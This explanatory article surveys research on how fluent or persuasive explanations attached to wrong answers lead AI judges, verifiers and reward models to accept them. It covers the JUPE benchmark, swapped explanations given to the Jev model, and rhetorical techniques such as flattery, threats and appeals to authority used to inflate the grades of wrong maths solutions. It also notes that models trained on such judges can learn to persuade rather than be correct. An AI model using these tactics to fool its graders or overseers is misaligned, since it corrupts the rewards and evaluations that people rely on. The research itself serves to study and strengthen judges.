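# How persuasive wrong answers sway AI judges, and whether training on ranked explanations prevents it

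## How a selector picks among candidate answers

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Developers use this by having a model write several candidate answers and having a trained model, sometimes another copy of the first, choose one to keep. Any trained model that makes this choice is a selector. A candidate usually comes with an explanation, meaning the reasoning or justification for the answer, and the selector reads both the answer and the explanation. A distractor is a wrong candidate that competes with a correct one, whether or not it has an explanation.

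*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems that researchers still use. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. A correct candidate reasons that four times two dozen is 96 cookies, or six each. A distractor might count each batch as one dozen, divide 48 by 16 and get three, in steps that look just as tidy. The selector has to choose using only the question, the candidates' text and its own reasoning, without an answer key.

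How strongly can a fluent explanation sway a selector towards a wrong answer, and does it help to train the selector with a ranking loss? A ranking loss penalises the selector when it scores a wrong candidate close to or above a correct one for the same question. Experiments on such training are hard to interpret, because a selector may pick more right answers afterwards only because it has got better at the subject, even if persuasive wrong explanations sway it as easily as before.

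### The kinds of selector

A verifier outputs the probability that a solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions from it for every training problem, and then trained a separate model to predict which of them had reached the right final answer. The training labels were based only on that answer, not on the explanation. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, write a solution as a pair, s = (a, r), where a is the answer and r is the supporting reasoning. The verifier scores the whole pair along with the question, so the explanation feeds into the score even when the label is based only on the answer.

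A reward model is a selector whose scores also train the model that writes the answers. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards, separates discriminative reward models, which output a single number for a response, from generative ones, which write their assessment as text. An AI judge resembles the generative type. It is a language model prompted to assess candidates, and it commonly writes its reasons before giving a verdict. These categories overlap, because a verifier becomes a reward model when someone trains another model on its scores, and an AI judge can also supply rewards.

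Typed decision models write no text at all. The calling program supplies a situation, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The model computes a score z for every option, in the light of the other options on the list, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

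p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_l / T)

The sum runs over all the options, and the temperature T sharpens or flattens the resulting probabilities. With T = 1, three options that score 2, 1 and 0 receive probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Because the probabilities add up to one, an explanation that raises a distractor's score lowers the correct option's probability, even if the correct option's score does not change.

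A selector can be small. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, Zheng and Chen (2026) trained a separate answer reader for a language model of about four billion parameters, leaving the model itself unchanged. The reader is a matrix of 10,240 weights that turns the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into probabilities for up to four candidates. Zheng and Chen also trained two modules that control when the model reasons before answering and when the reader is used.

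TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial typed decision model, on 15 September 2026. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed the 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the release. They trace the design back to verifiers, reward models and search engine rerankers. They found no accuracy advantage from the typed output itself over reading an ordinary language model's probabilities for the answer labels. They also report that when such a model acts as a judge, its confidence is less informative on adversarial examples, so there is little reason yet to think that the format alone makes a selector harder to fool.

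### The candidate's explanation and the judge's reasons

A judge may write out reasons for its verdict before deciding. These are separate from the candidate's explanation, which argues for an answer and is written before the judge sees anything. Papers use the word "rationale" for both. Kawabata and Sugawara use it for the candidate's explanation, while *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the judge's reasons.

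An example from Wang and colleagues shows that a judge can reach the same verdict as a human expert for different reasons. A user had asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Given a pair of responses, two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the one the expert preferred. The expert had listed four relevant points, including that the losing response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. The reasons o3 gave matched three of these points, while o3-mini's matched none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji and credited the winning response for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the count. The heading was accurate, but a judge that accepts a response's description of itself without checking would presumably accept a false one too.

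Training can therefore teach a selector to score candidates' explanations better or teach a judge to write better reasons, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Typed decision models write no reasons of their own, so they allow a fairly clean test of how candidates' explanations affect the choice. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) had Jev and other models choose among bare answers and then among answers paired with reasons, so that choices on the same question could be compared with and without the reasons.

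### Best-of-N and the other uses

The most common way to use a selector is best-of-N sampling. A model writes N candidate answers to a question, the selector scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The procedure does not check whether that answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 and found that adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, using the same idea with the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic did not offer the method in the model it released at the time.

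Choosing among several answers can improve accuracy because a model that fails on one attempt often succeeds on another. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for AI agents, and calculated that a perfect selector would solve 98.9% of the tasks from that pool. Their own selector reached 86.5% on the benchmark. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), more samples improve accuracy only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

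Researchers also use selectors to grade whole models, by having a judge compare two models' responses to many prompts and counting each model's wins. Mistakes that affect both models equally do little damage here because they roughly cancel in the total. They don't cancel in best-of-N, where someone receives a wrong answer each time the selector picks one.

The remaining use is to supply the reward in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a move from exact checkers, which work for maths and code, to AI judges that score responses against a rubric in fields with no fixed ground truth. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that evaluation becomes circular if the same family of judges supplies the reward and grades the result. A style of explanation that persuades the judge without being correct would raise both the reward and the final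 grade.

### Scoring alone or side by side

In pointwise judging, the selector scores each answer alone, while in pairwise judging it compares two answers and chooses one. Some systems give it a longer list.

Comparing responses directly instead of scoring them separately can make a large difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses both ways. When it scored responses separately from 0 to 100, it gave both members of a pair the same score in 59.8% of cases. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in 3.9%. Landesberg measures a judge's usefulness by recovery, the share of the improvement from random to perfect choice that the judge captures. Recovery was 21.1% for separate (pointwise) scoring and 61.2% for direct (pairwise) comparison, though the pairs include 500 easy ones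 that inflate the overall recovery. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference labels favoured one response. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of these, so the judge could distinguish many responses that it had scored equally. *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, likewise found that models assign scores more reliably when they see two responses side by side.

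Pairwise judging takes more computation because comparing every pair requires 6 comparisons for 4 candidates and 496 for 32. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number by comparing each candidate only with a few front-runners. To reduce ties, their selector averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability a language model assigns to each, whereas a standard judge reports only the most likely score. A judge that rarely ties is not necessarily robust, and Landesberg cites evidence that comparing candidates can amplify a judge's biases.

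Landesberg's larger experiment matters for reading almost any reported accuracy for a selector, because it shows that a judge can agree with reference scores overall and still choose poorly among answers to the same prompt. Across 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. Yet the judge captured only 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, since some prompts draw better responses than others from every model, and both sets of scores reflected that. Best-of-N depends on ranking answers to a single prompt, where the correlation was 0.27.

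### Why rare mistakes matter

Suppose a selector is good enough that each wrong candidate has only a 5% chance, independent of the others, of having an explanation that outscores every correct candidate. With 4 wrong candidates, the selector picks a wrong answer 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). With 32, it picks one 80.6% of the time (1 − 0.95³²). Even if the chance per candidate were 1%, it would pick a wrong answer 27.5% of the time with 32 wrong candidates.

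The calculation simplifies by treating the wrong candidates as independent. They all compete with the same best correct candidate, so many distractors can beat it at once when it is weak. Candidates from the same model may also share a mistake. If all 32 won or lost together, the failure rate would stay at 5%. A bigger batch also usually brings more correct candidates, which raises the score that a distractor has to beat. Real failure rates are probably well below 80.6%, but extra distractors still raise them whenever they bring some new chances to fool the selector.

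In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their six-billion-parameter verifier rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a wide enough search turns up solutions that fool the verifier.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this should happen. A correct answer wins only if the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the wrong ones. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, so averages decide the matter at first. With many samples only the extreme scores count. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, and wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The top wrong score catches up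 with the top correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w their standard deviations. If correct answers score one point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1.0 for correct and 1.4 for wrong answers, n* is about 23. The formula is an approximation for large batches and assumes that the model draws its candidates independently.

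Yano and colleagues then applied six reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generating model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. A selector can therefore do well on typical pairs of correct and wrong answers, yet choose wrongly from a large set because a few wrong answers score highest. The spread does not show why those answers score so well. Their explanations may be persuasive, or the selector may be unable to do the maths.

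Errors in a selector's scores may do less harm when the scores are used for training than when they are used to pick an answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes that post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible for scattered errors, since training averages over many rewards while best-of-N relies on a single top score. The conclusion is less reassuring if a selector consistently overrates one style of explanation, because the model in training can learn to write that way. Wang and colleagues point to reward models that do well on fixed test sets but then fail to guide training. They attribute this failure to shortcuts the reward models learned from labels that record only which response people preferred.

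## What an attached explanation does to the verdict

Researchers can test whether a wrong answer scores highly because of its explanation by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the text attached to it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about images, where the picture can show that an answer is wrong however persuasive the explanation is.

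### Fourteen judges of image questions

Cai and colleagues named their benchmark JUPE, for Judge Under Plausible Explanation. Its questions concern medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 180 of them, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. Each of 14 AI judges then saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key, and picked one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two lower verdicts count as a rejection.

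The judges saw every answer several times, with different text attached. The baseline had no explanation. The plain explanation was a justification of 80 to 100 words that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after the fact, and the step-by-step explanation was the reasoning it had produced along with the answer. For the persuasive versions, GPT-5.4 mini rewrote that reasoning using 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. There were also two controls. The empty explanation was a fixed paragraph about examining the image carefully that didn't mention the question. The mismatched explanation was step-by-step reasoning for a different question in the same field. For example, a question about countries' GDP might come with reasoning about Tajikistan's disease burden.

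Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With plain explanations they rejected 29.7%, and the step-by-step and persuasive versions had about the same effect. The judges also reversed confident verdicts, accepting 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect once a plausible explanation was attached. Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, since the judges accepted 10% of the same answers when the explanation was empty.

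Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers (23.3% without explanations, 12.6% with plain ones). The average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 correct ones, which left it with three fewer correct verdicts out of 180. The accuracy of one judge, Gemma 3-27B, rose even though its rejection of wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. Judged by accuracy alone, explanations would have seemed harmless or slightly helpful.

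### Threshold and discriminability

The judges might have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept any answer. Either change could explain these figures, and signal detection theory separates the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a test result indicates disease or whether a defendant is guilty. Cai and colleagues take their measures from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999).

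The theory assumes a judge forms an impression of how well supported each answer is. The impressions of wrong answers follow a bell curve, and those of correct answers follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher on the scale. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. A judge with a d′ of zero can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the point above which the judge accepts an answer. It is measured from the midpoint between the two centres, so c is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

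Both can be calculated from two rejection rates:

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½ [ z(W) + z(C) ]

Here W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and C is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers.

Without explanations, the mean rates are W = 0.424 and C = 0.233, with z values of −0.192 and −0.729, so discriminability is 0.54 and the threshold is −0.46. With plain explanations, the mean rates are W = 0.297 and C = 0.126, with z values of −0.533 and −1.146, so discriminability is 0.61 and the threshold is −0.84. The threshold drops by 0.38, while discriminability rises by less than 0.08.

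This shortcut averages the judges' rates before applying the formulas. Cai and colleagues apply the formulas to each judge and then average the results, which gives slightly different figures (−0.39 and +0.04) because z is nonlinear. The table shows their figures, with changes measured from the condition without explanations.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in threshold | Change in d′ |
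|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The evidence for a lower threshold is strong. With plain explanations, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.50 to −0.29, and the threshold fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The evidence that discriminability stayed the same is weaker, because the interval for its change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and a loss of 0.16 would be considerable for judges that start at about half a unit. Average discriminability was flat, but the judges varied a good deal, with about half rising and the others falling.

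The rejection rates that suggest a lower threshold could also mean that an explanation makes every answer look better supported by the same amount while the judge's standard stays where it was. The rates would be exactly the same in either case, but the consequences for best-of-N differ. An equal boost can change the winner when only some candidates have explanations, but not when all of them do, because their order stays the same.

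If a judge with a d′ of 0.54 compared two answers without explanations and chose the one it scored higher, a random correct answer would beat a random wrong one in 65% of pairs. If only the wrong answer had a plain explanation, and this raised its score by 0.38, the correct answer would win in 54% of pairs. If both had explanations, it would win in about 67%. These percentages are rough extrapolations, because JUPE never shows a judge two answers together. They suggest that when answers compete, the harm depends on how much more explanations help one than the other.

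### What makes the judges more lenient

The two controls narrow down the cause of the leniency. The empty explanation made the judges very slightly stricter, so extra text alone does not make them lenient. With mismatched explanations, the judges rejected more than half of the correct answers, although the instructions asked only whether the final answer was right. They were evidently assessing the answer and its explanation together. The judges became lenient only when the text supported the answer it came with.

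Beyond that, the style of the argument made little difference. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 41 techniques averaged between 1.84 and 2.97, compared with about 1.5 for plain and step-by-step explanations. A technique's rating did not correlate with how much it lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, which scored highest, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and a dense, factual style, which scored lowest, lowered it by 14.4. However, no technique averaged as high as the middle of the scale, and GPT-5.4 mini was told not to invent visual details. The result therefore doesn't show what stronger rhetoric would do, and Cai and colleagues cite other work in which embedded persuasion raised the scores of wrong solutions.

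Presentation had a larger effect than rhetoric. In the main experiment, the answer and the explanation appeared in separate fields. Cai and colleagues also merged them into one response that ended with the answer, which is closer to how candidates reach a selector in practice. For the six open-source judges they tested this way, a plain explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 23 points on a 100-point scale, up from 14. On a separate set of questions about finding objects in everyday scenes, they drew a red box around the object that the answer named, which shows where the object is but gives no reason to think it is the right one. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% when the box was added.

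The main set behind these figures was hard. The judges answered only 52.1% of its questions correctly on their own, and a judge that can't work out the answer has some reason to rely on an argument. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions, each paired with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges answered 93.2% of the easy questions correctly on their own. They rejected about 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 77% with a persuasive one. The effect is roughly half as large as on the hard questions, but it appears even in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered every easy question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6 points. The easy set contains no correct candidates, so it can't show whether the threshold or discriminability changed.

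Most of the drop on the main set came from the eight open-source judges, which lost about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary judges lost between 4 and 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain explanations. It rose by almost exactly the same amount with the empty explanation, so what the plain explanations argued seems to have made no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reacted least of all the judges to mismatched text. Skill at answering the questions does not account for this resistance, because Gemini 3 Flash answered more of them correctly and was still swayed. Extra reasoning time might account for it. Cai and colleagues set each proprietary model to the lowest level of reasoning that its interface offered, which was "low" for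 Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for OpenAI's.

GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, rejected more wrong answers (up from 28.1% to 38.5%) and fewer correct ones, so its discriminability improved by 0.50. But more than half of that improvement also appeared with the empty explanation, which contains no information. On the object-finding questions, plain explanations swayed Luna only slightly, reducing its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. That is a loss of 4.2 points, compared with an average of 15.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also lost at most 4.2 points, while the open-source judges lost 20.3 on average. Stronger models therefore seem harder to sway, though not immune, since GPT-5.4 still lost 8 points on the main set.

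### Warning the judge, or having it solve the problem first

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues tested five such sentences on ten judges, using persuasive explanations. Before any was added, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when no explanation was attached and 24.4% when one was. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, left the second figure at about 25%, and asking them to summarise the explanation first also had no effect. The figure rose to 30.4% when they were told to be conservative about accepting answers, and to 27.5% when they were told to work out their own answer first.

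Calculated from these mean rates, discriminability (d′) stays between 0.51 and 0.55 in all four cases: without explanations, with them, with the conservative instruction and with solving first. The threshold (c) falls from −0.50 to −0.95 when explanations are added, then recovers to −0.79 with the conservative instruction and −0.86 with solving first. Both methods therefore make the judges a little stricter, but scarcely better at spotting errors. About three quarters of the average gain from the conservative instruction came from two small Gemma models. One of them, Gemma 3-12B, nearly doubled its rejection of wrong answers, to 48.5%, but its rejection of correct answers also rose, from 9.8% to 24.8%.

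The same doubt applies to any training method that makes a judge reject more wrong answers. Unless the researchers also report how often the trained judge rejects correct answers, the training may only have made it stricter, which a sentence in the prompt can also do.

The test of solving first was weak, though. The judge was told to determine its own answer but to output nothing except its verdict, so it had nowhere to write out a solution. In a separate experiment, six open-source judges did reason in writing before their verdicts. Plain explanations then raised the ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points, compared with 14.1 without the written reasoning. But reasoning first also raised the ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation attached, by about 6 points. A fairer test would have the judge commit to a written answer before seeing the candidate's explanation, which neither experiment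 did.

### Choosing among answers that all have explanations

In best-of-N, the selector compares candidates, and the correct one usually has an explanation too. Chung and colleagues tested something closer to this with Jev, the typed decision model. Their questions come from nine existing tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or intend. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the correct answers and wrote an explanation for every option. It had to support the correct option with evidence from the story and give each wrong one a plausible but mistaken argument.

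In the first experiment, Jev answered 249 questions that it had got right earlier. It was right 96.4% of the time without explanations, 96.8% with identical filler text on every option, and 99.0% when every option had its own explanation. Chung and colleagues then swapped the explanations for the correct answer and one distractor, and accuracy fell to 25.3%. Mistakes in the answer key do not explain the fall. On the 219 questions where a majority of three human annotators settled on a single answer, which always matched the key, accuracy with swapped explanations was 24.9%.

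Swapping the explanations attaches the bad one to the right answer and the sound one to the wrong answer, so the 25.3% is not a clean measure of how strongly bad reasoning attracts a selector. Suppose that Sam puts some keys in a drawer and goes out, and Mia then moves them to a bag. The question is where Sam will look. The right answer is the drawer, and the sound explanation is that Sam did not see Mia move the keys. After the swap, that explanation is attached to "the bag". A selector that checks both explanations against the story and picks the option with the sound one will answer "the bag", which is wrong even though the selector recognised the better reasoning.

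Other results from Chung and colleagues fit this reading. On 1,554 questions that Jev had previously got wrong, it scored 10.0% without explanations and 71.0% when each option had its own explanation. Jev still scored 69.4% when every option had the same sound explanation. The explanation's position could no longer favour any option, so Jev must have been using its content. In another experiment, eight models chose from a list that paired every answer with every explanation. All eight picked a wrong answer with the sound explanation more often than the right answer with an unsound one. The shares were 23.8% and 13.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2% and 1.6% for Jev.

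The swap therefore reveals a weakness in how Jev connects an explanation to the option it belongs to. Jev had been told in its instructions that the explanations were untrusted and that a bad one did not make its answer wrong, but this evidently did not help much. The weakness may not matter often in practice, because a model that writes a candidate answer rarely attaches a sound argument for a different one. Ordinarily, every option has its own explanation. In that case the distractors also had plausible arguments, and Jev did slightly better than it did on answers without explanations.

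These 249 questions were easy for Jev, and the 1,554 were ones it had failed, so neither group shows the typical effect. Chung and colleagues also had explanations written for 2,958 other questions. With each answer's own explanation attached, Jev's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 91.8%. Wrong answers that became right (repair) made up 7.0% of the questions, and right answers that became wrong (damage) made up 3.3%. The explanations therefore corrected more than half of Jev's errors and turned about one in 27 of its correct answers wrong. The other seven models' accuracy also rose, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

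Persuasion may explain little of even the damage. When Jev answered the 249 easy questions a second time, without any explanations, it got 3.6% wrong, perhaps partly because half of the repeat runs reversed the order of the options. That is about the same rate of loss as the one in 27. The comparison is loose because the two sets of questions differ, but it means the 3.3 points can't be taken as the share of answers that misleading explanations overturned.

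With the list of all combinations, damage on the new questions rose to 7.1 points. Repair was 6.7 points, so accuracy fell by only 0.4 points even though nearly 14% of the outcomes switched between right and wrong. Some of the extra damage comes from the longer list, and some from invalid responses, which were counted as errors. Across all the questions in this format, 4.7% of Jev's responses were invalid, nearly always because the probabilities added up to about 0.01 more or less than one.

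The gains also come partly from well-argued hints rather than better judgement, because GPT-6.1-Sol knew the correct answer when it wrote the explanations. In best-of-N, the model that writes the candidates has no answer key, so its explanation for a correct answer may be no better than its explanation for a wrong one. Chung and colleagues show that misleading explanations do limited harm when they compete with a good one, but they don't test what happens when the correct candidate is poorly argued.

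### People's ratings of plausibility

People respond to such arguments too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. One asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private (the correct answer is the bedroom). For each question, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each. People read one or both arguments about a single answer, then rated how plausible it was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each combination of answer and arguments, giving 3,000 ratings. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

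Supporting arguments raised people's average rating of distractors by 0.47 on Social IQA and 0.45 on CommonsenseQA, and lowered their average rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The gap between the two shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.05 on CommonsenseQA. In JUPE, by contrast, explanations made judges more lenient toward correct and wrong answers alike. The smaller gap here looks more like a loss of discriminability than a lower threshold. It is only a rough proxy for d′, because average ratings ignore how widely individual ratings vary.

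Palta and colleagues suggest that arguments for correct answers made those answers less convincing to people because people expect others to say no more than they need to. They may therefore take an argument that something obvious is "plausible" as a hint that it is only plausible. The study did not test this explanation. The 17 language models given the same material did not react this way. Supporting arguments raised their ratings of both correct answers and distractors. Distractors gained more, but they also had more room to rise on the five-point scale.

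Palta and colleagues compared the full distribution of people's ratings with and without supporting arguments and found a statistically significant difference on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.001) but not on Social IQA (p = 0.069). They also report that answers with a higher initial rating gained less from an argument, which they call anchoring. Part of that pattern is regression to the mean, since an answer rated too high by chance the first time will tend to be rated lower the next, whatever people read in between. The length of the argument had almost no relation to the size of the change.

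A higher rating for a distractor is not always a mistake, either. Common-sense questions rarely have an impossible option, and a good argument can draw attention to circumstances in which an unlikely answer would be true. Palta and colleagues give the example of a dropped glass, which might well bounce if it landed on a trampoline. Even with an argument in their favour, distractors averaged about 2.8, a full point below correct answers, so the typical person would still have chosen the correct answer.

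When people read arguments both for and against an answer, the gap in scores between correct answers and distractors was smaller than when they read no argument. It was 0.97 on Social IQA and 1.46 on CommonsenseQA. Arguments against an answer had a stronger effect than arguments for it, and they lowered the scores of correct answers most, by 1.39 points on Social IQA and 1.08 on CommonsenseQA.

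## Whether rhetoric, length and side-by-side comparison make selectors easier to sway

Most judges are more lenient toward a wrong answer when it comes with an explanation, but the size of the effect may depend on the text's wording, length and layout, and on whether the judge sees a rival answer beside it. Researchers have varied each of these factors, mostly in separate experiments with different judges. Many of these experiments give only the wrong answer the more persuasive presentation, or measure agreement with people's preferences instead of correctness, so a large effect does not always mean that a selector would pick more wrong answers.

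### Persuasive language in wrong maths solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive language raises the scores of wrong solutions to maths problems. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to university-level material. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with a deliberate error in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning was coherent enough to follow. Fourteen judges, the newest of them GPT-4.1 mini, scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language that left the mathematics unchanged.

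The additions used seven techniques. The table shows how each one changed the scores from four of the judges (Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o) on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique. Hwang and colleagues' averages leave out every case where the score did not rise. The last column averages all 24 cases in their detailed results.

| Technique | What it appeals to | Average change where the score rose | Average change in all cases |
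|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's earlier verdicts | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The effort behind the solution | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The judge's role as a logical assessor | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge's expertise | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Wide agreement | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Difficult circumstances | +0.89% | −1.0% |

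The headline increase of up to 8% comes from one judge on one benchmark. GPT-3.5-turbo's average score for solutions to a set of competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the solutions appealed to consistency. Across all four judges and all seven techniques, the average increase was about 1%, or 0.04 of a point on the five-point scale.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, but GPT-4o was vulnerable only to some techniques. The scores it gave rose in only 14 of 42 cases and fell by 0.7% on average. Claims of wide agreement lowered them by 4.5%, as if GPT-4o penalized solutions for making the appeal. Reciprocity and consistency still raised its scores by about 1.6% each. A developer who tested GPT-4o only with flattery or pity would have missed this vulnerability.

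Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores more often than the 8B version did, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. Qwen 2.5 72B raised its scores less often than the 14B version, but appeals to consistency shifted its scores more (4.0% against about 2.4%). *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests for 12 biases, including those towards authority and assertiveness, similarly finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, remain highly susceptible to several of them. These comparisons involve models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026.

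Hwang and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity or reciprocity. Having the judge write out its reasoning tended to make it easier to sway, because the persuasive language appeared in its reasons. Combining persuasion techniques also had a larger effect. Consistency and identity together raised this judge's scores by 7.8% on average, about twice the sum of their separate effects.

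The scoring experiments used only wrong solutions, so the results can't show whether persuasion lowered the judges' threshold for accepting any solution or their ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The baseline scores suggest a larger problem than persuasion. Without persuasive language, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the wrong solutions an average of 4.15 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 3.05. A solution with one error may deserve partial credit, but a selector that gives it 4.15 leaves little room for a correct solution to score higher.

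### Why JUPE found no extra effect of rhetoric

In JUPE, persuasive explanations had about the same effect as plain ones, and using more rhetorical techniques did not further reduce how often judges rejected wrong answers. The two studies differ in task, judges and measure, and the difference in measure probably explains much of the apparent conflict.

JUPE's main experiment recorded whether a judge accepted or rejected an answer. Hwang and colleagues recorded average scores, which can show changes too small to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Their strongest technique, consistency, raised the average score by only about 0.11 of a point out of 5, or 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. When Cai and colleagues had judges rate wrong answers on a 100-point scale, a plain explanation raised the ratings by 14 points, or by 23 when the answer and the explanation formed a single response. The scales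 and judges are not strictly comparable, but an added appeal seems to raise ratings between a tenth and a sixth as much as an explanation does. An effect of that size would be hard to see in JUPE's acceptance rates.

The studies also used rhetoric differently. Hwang and colleagues added it to a complete solution, whereas Cai and colleagues rewrote the reasoning, which may have replaced some of the substance with rhetoric. JUPE ranked techniques by how rhetorical they were, which may be the wrong scale. Pity and appeals to an expert are both rhetorical, yet in the maths experiment one lowered scores on average and the other raised them. If the kind of appeal matters more than the amount, a correlation with the amount will be close to zero.

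The choice of judge also matters. Averaged over all the techniques, persuasion raised the scores GPT-3.5-turbo gave by 2.4% and lowered those GPT-4o gave by 0.7%. The effect of the task is harder to judge, because neither study ran its techniques on the other's material. The high baseline scores suggest that these judges did not check the maths very thoroughly, so maths may not be the safer subject, even though a judge can check every step from the text alone.

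### Confident falsehoods of different lengths

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had judges choose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the true answer in neutral language, and another defended the false answer with emotion and no sign of doubt. A third copy picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The two sides could not reply to each other and had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters each played all three roles.

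Agarwal and Khanna weight each verdict by the judge's confidence, so that a confident error counts for more than a hesitant one:

weighted error rate = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts)

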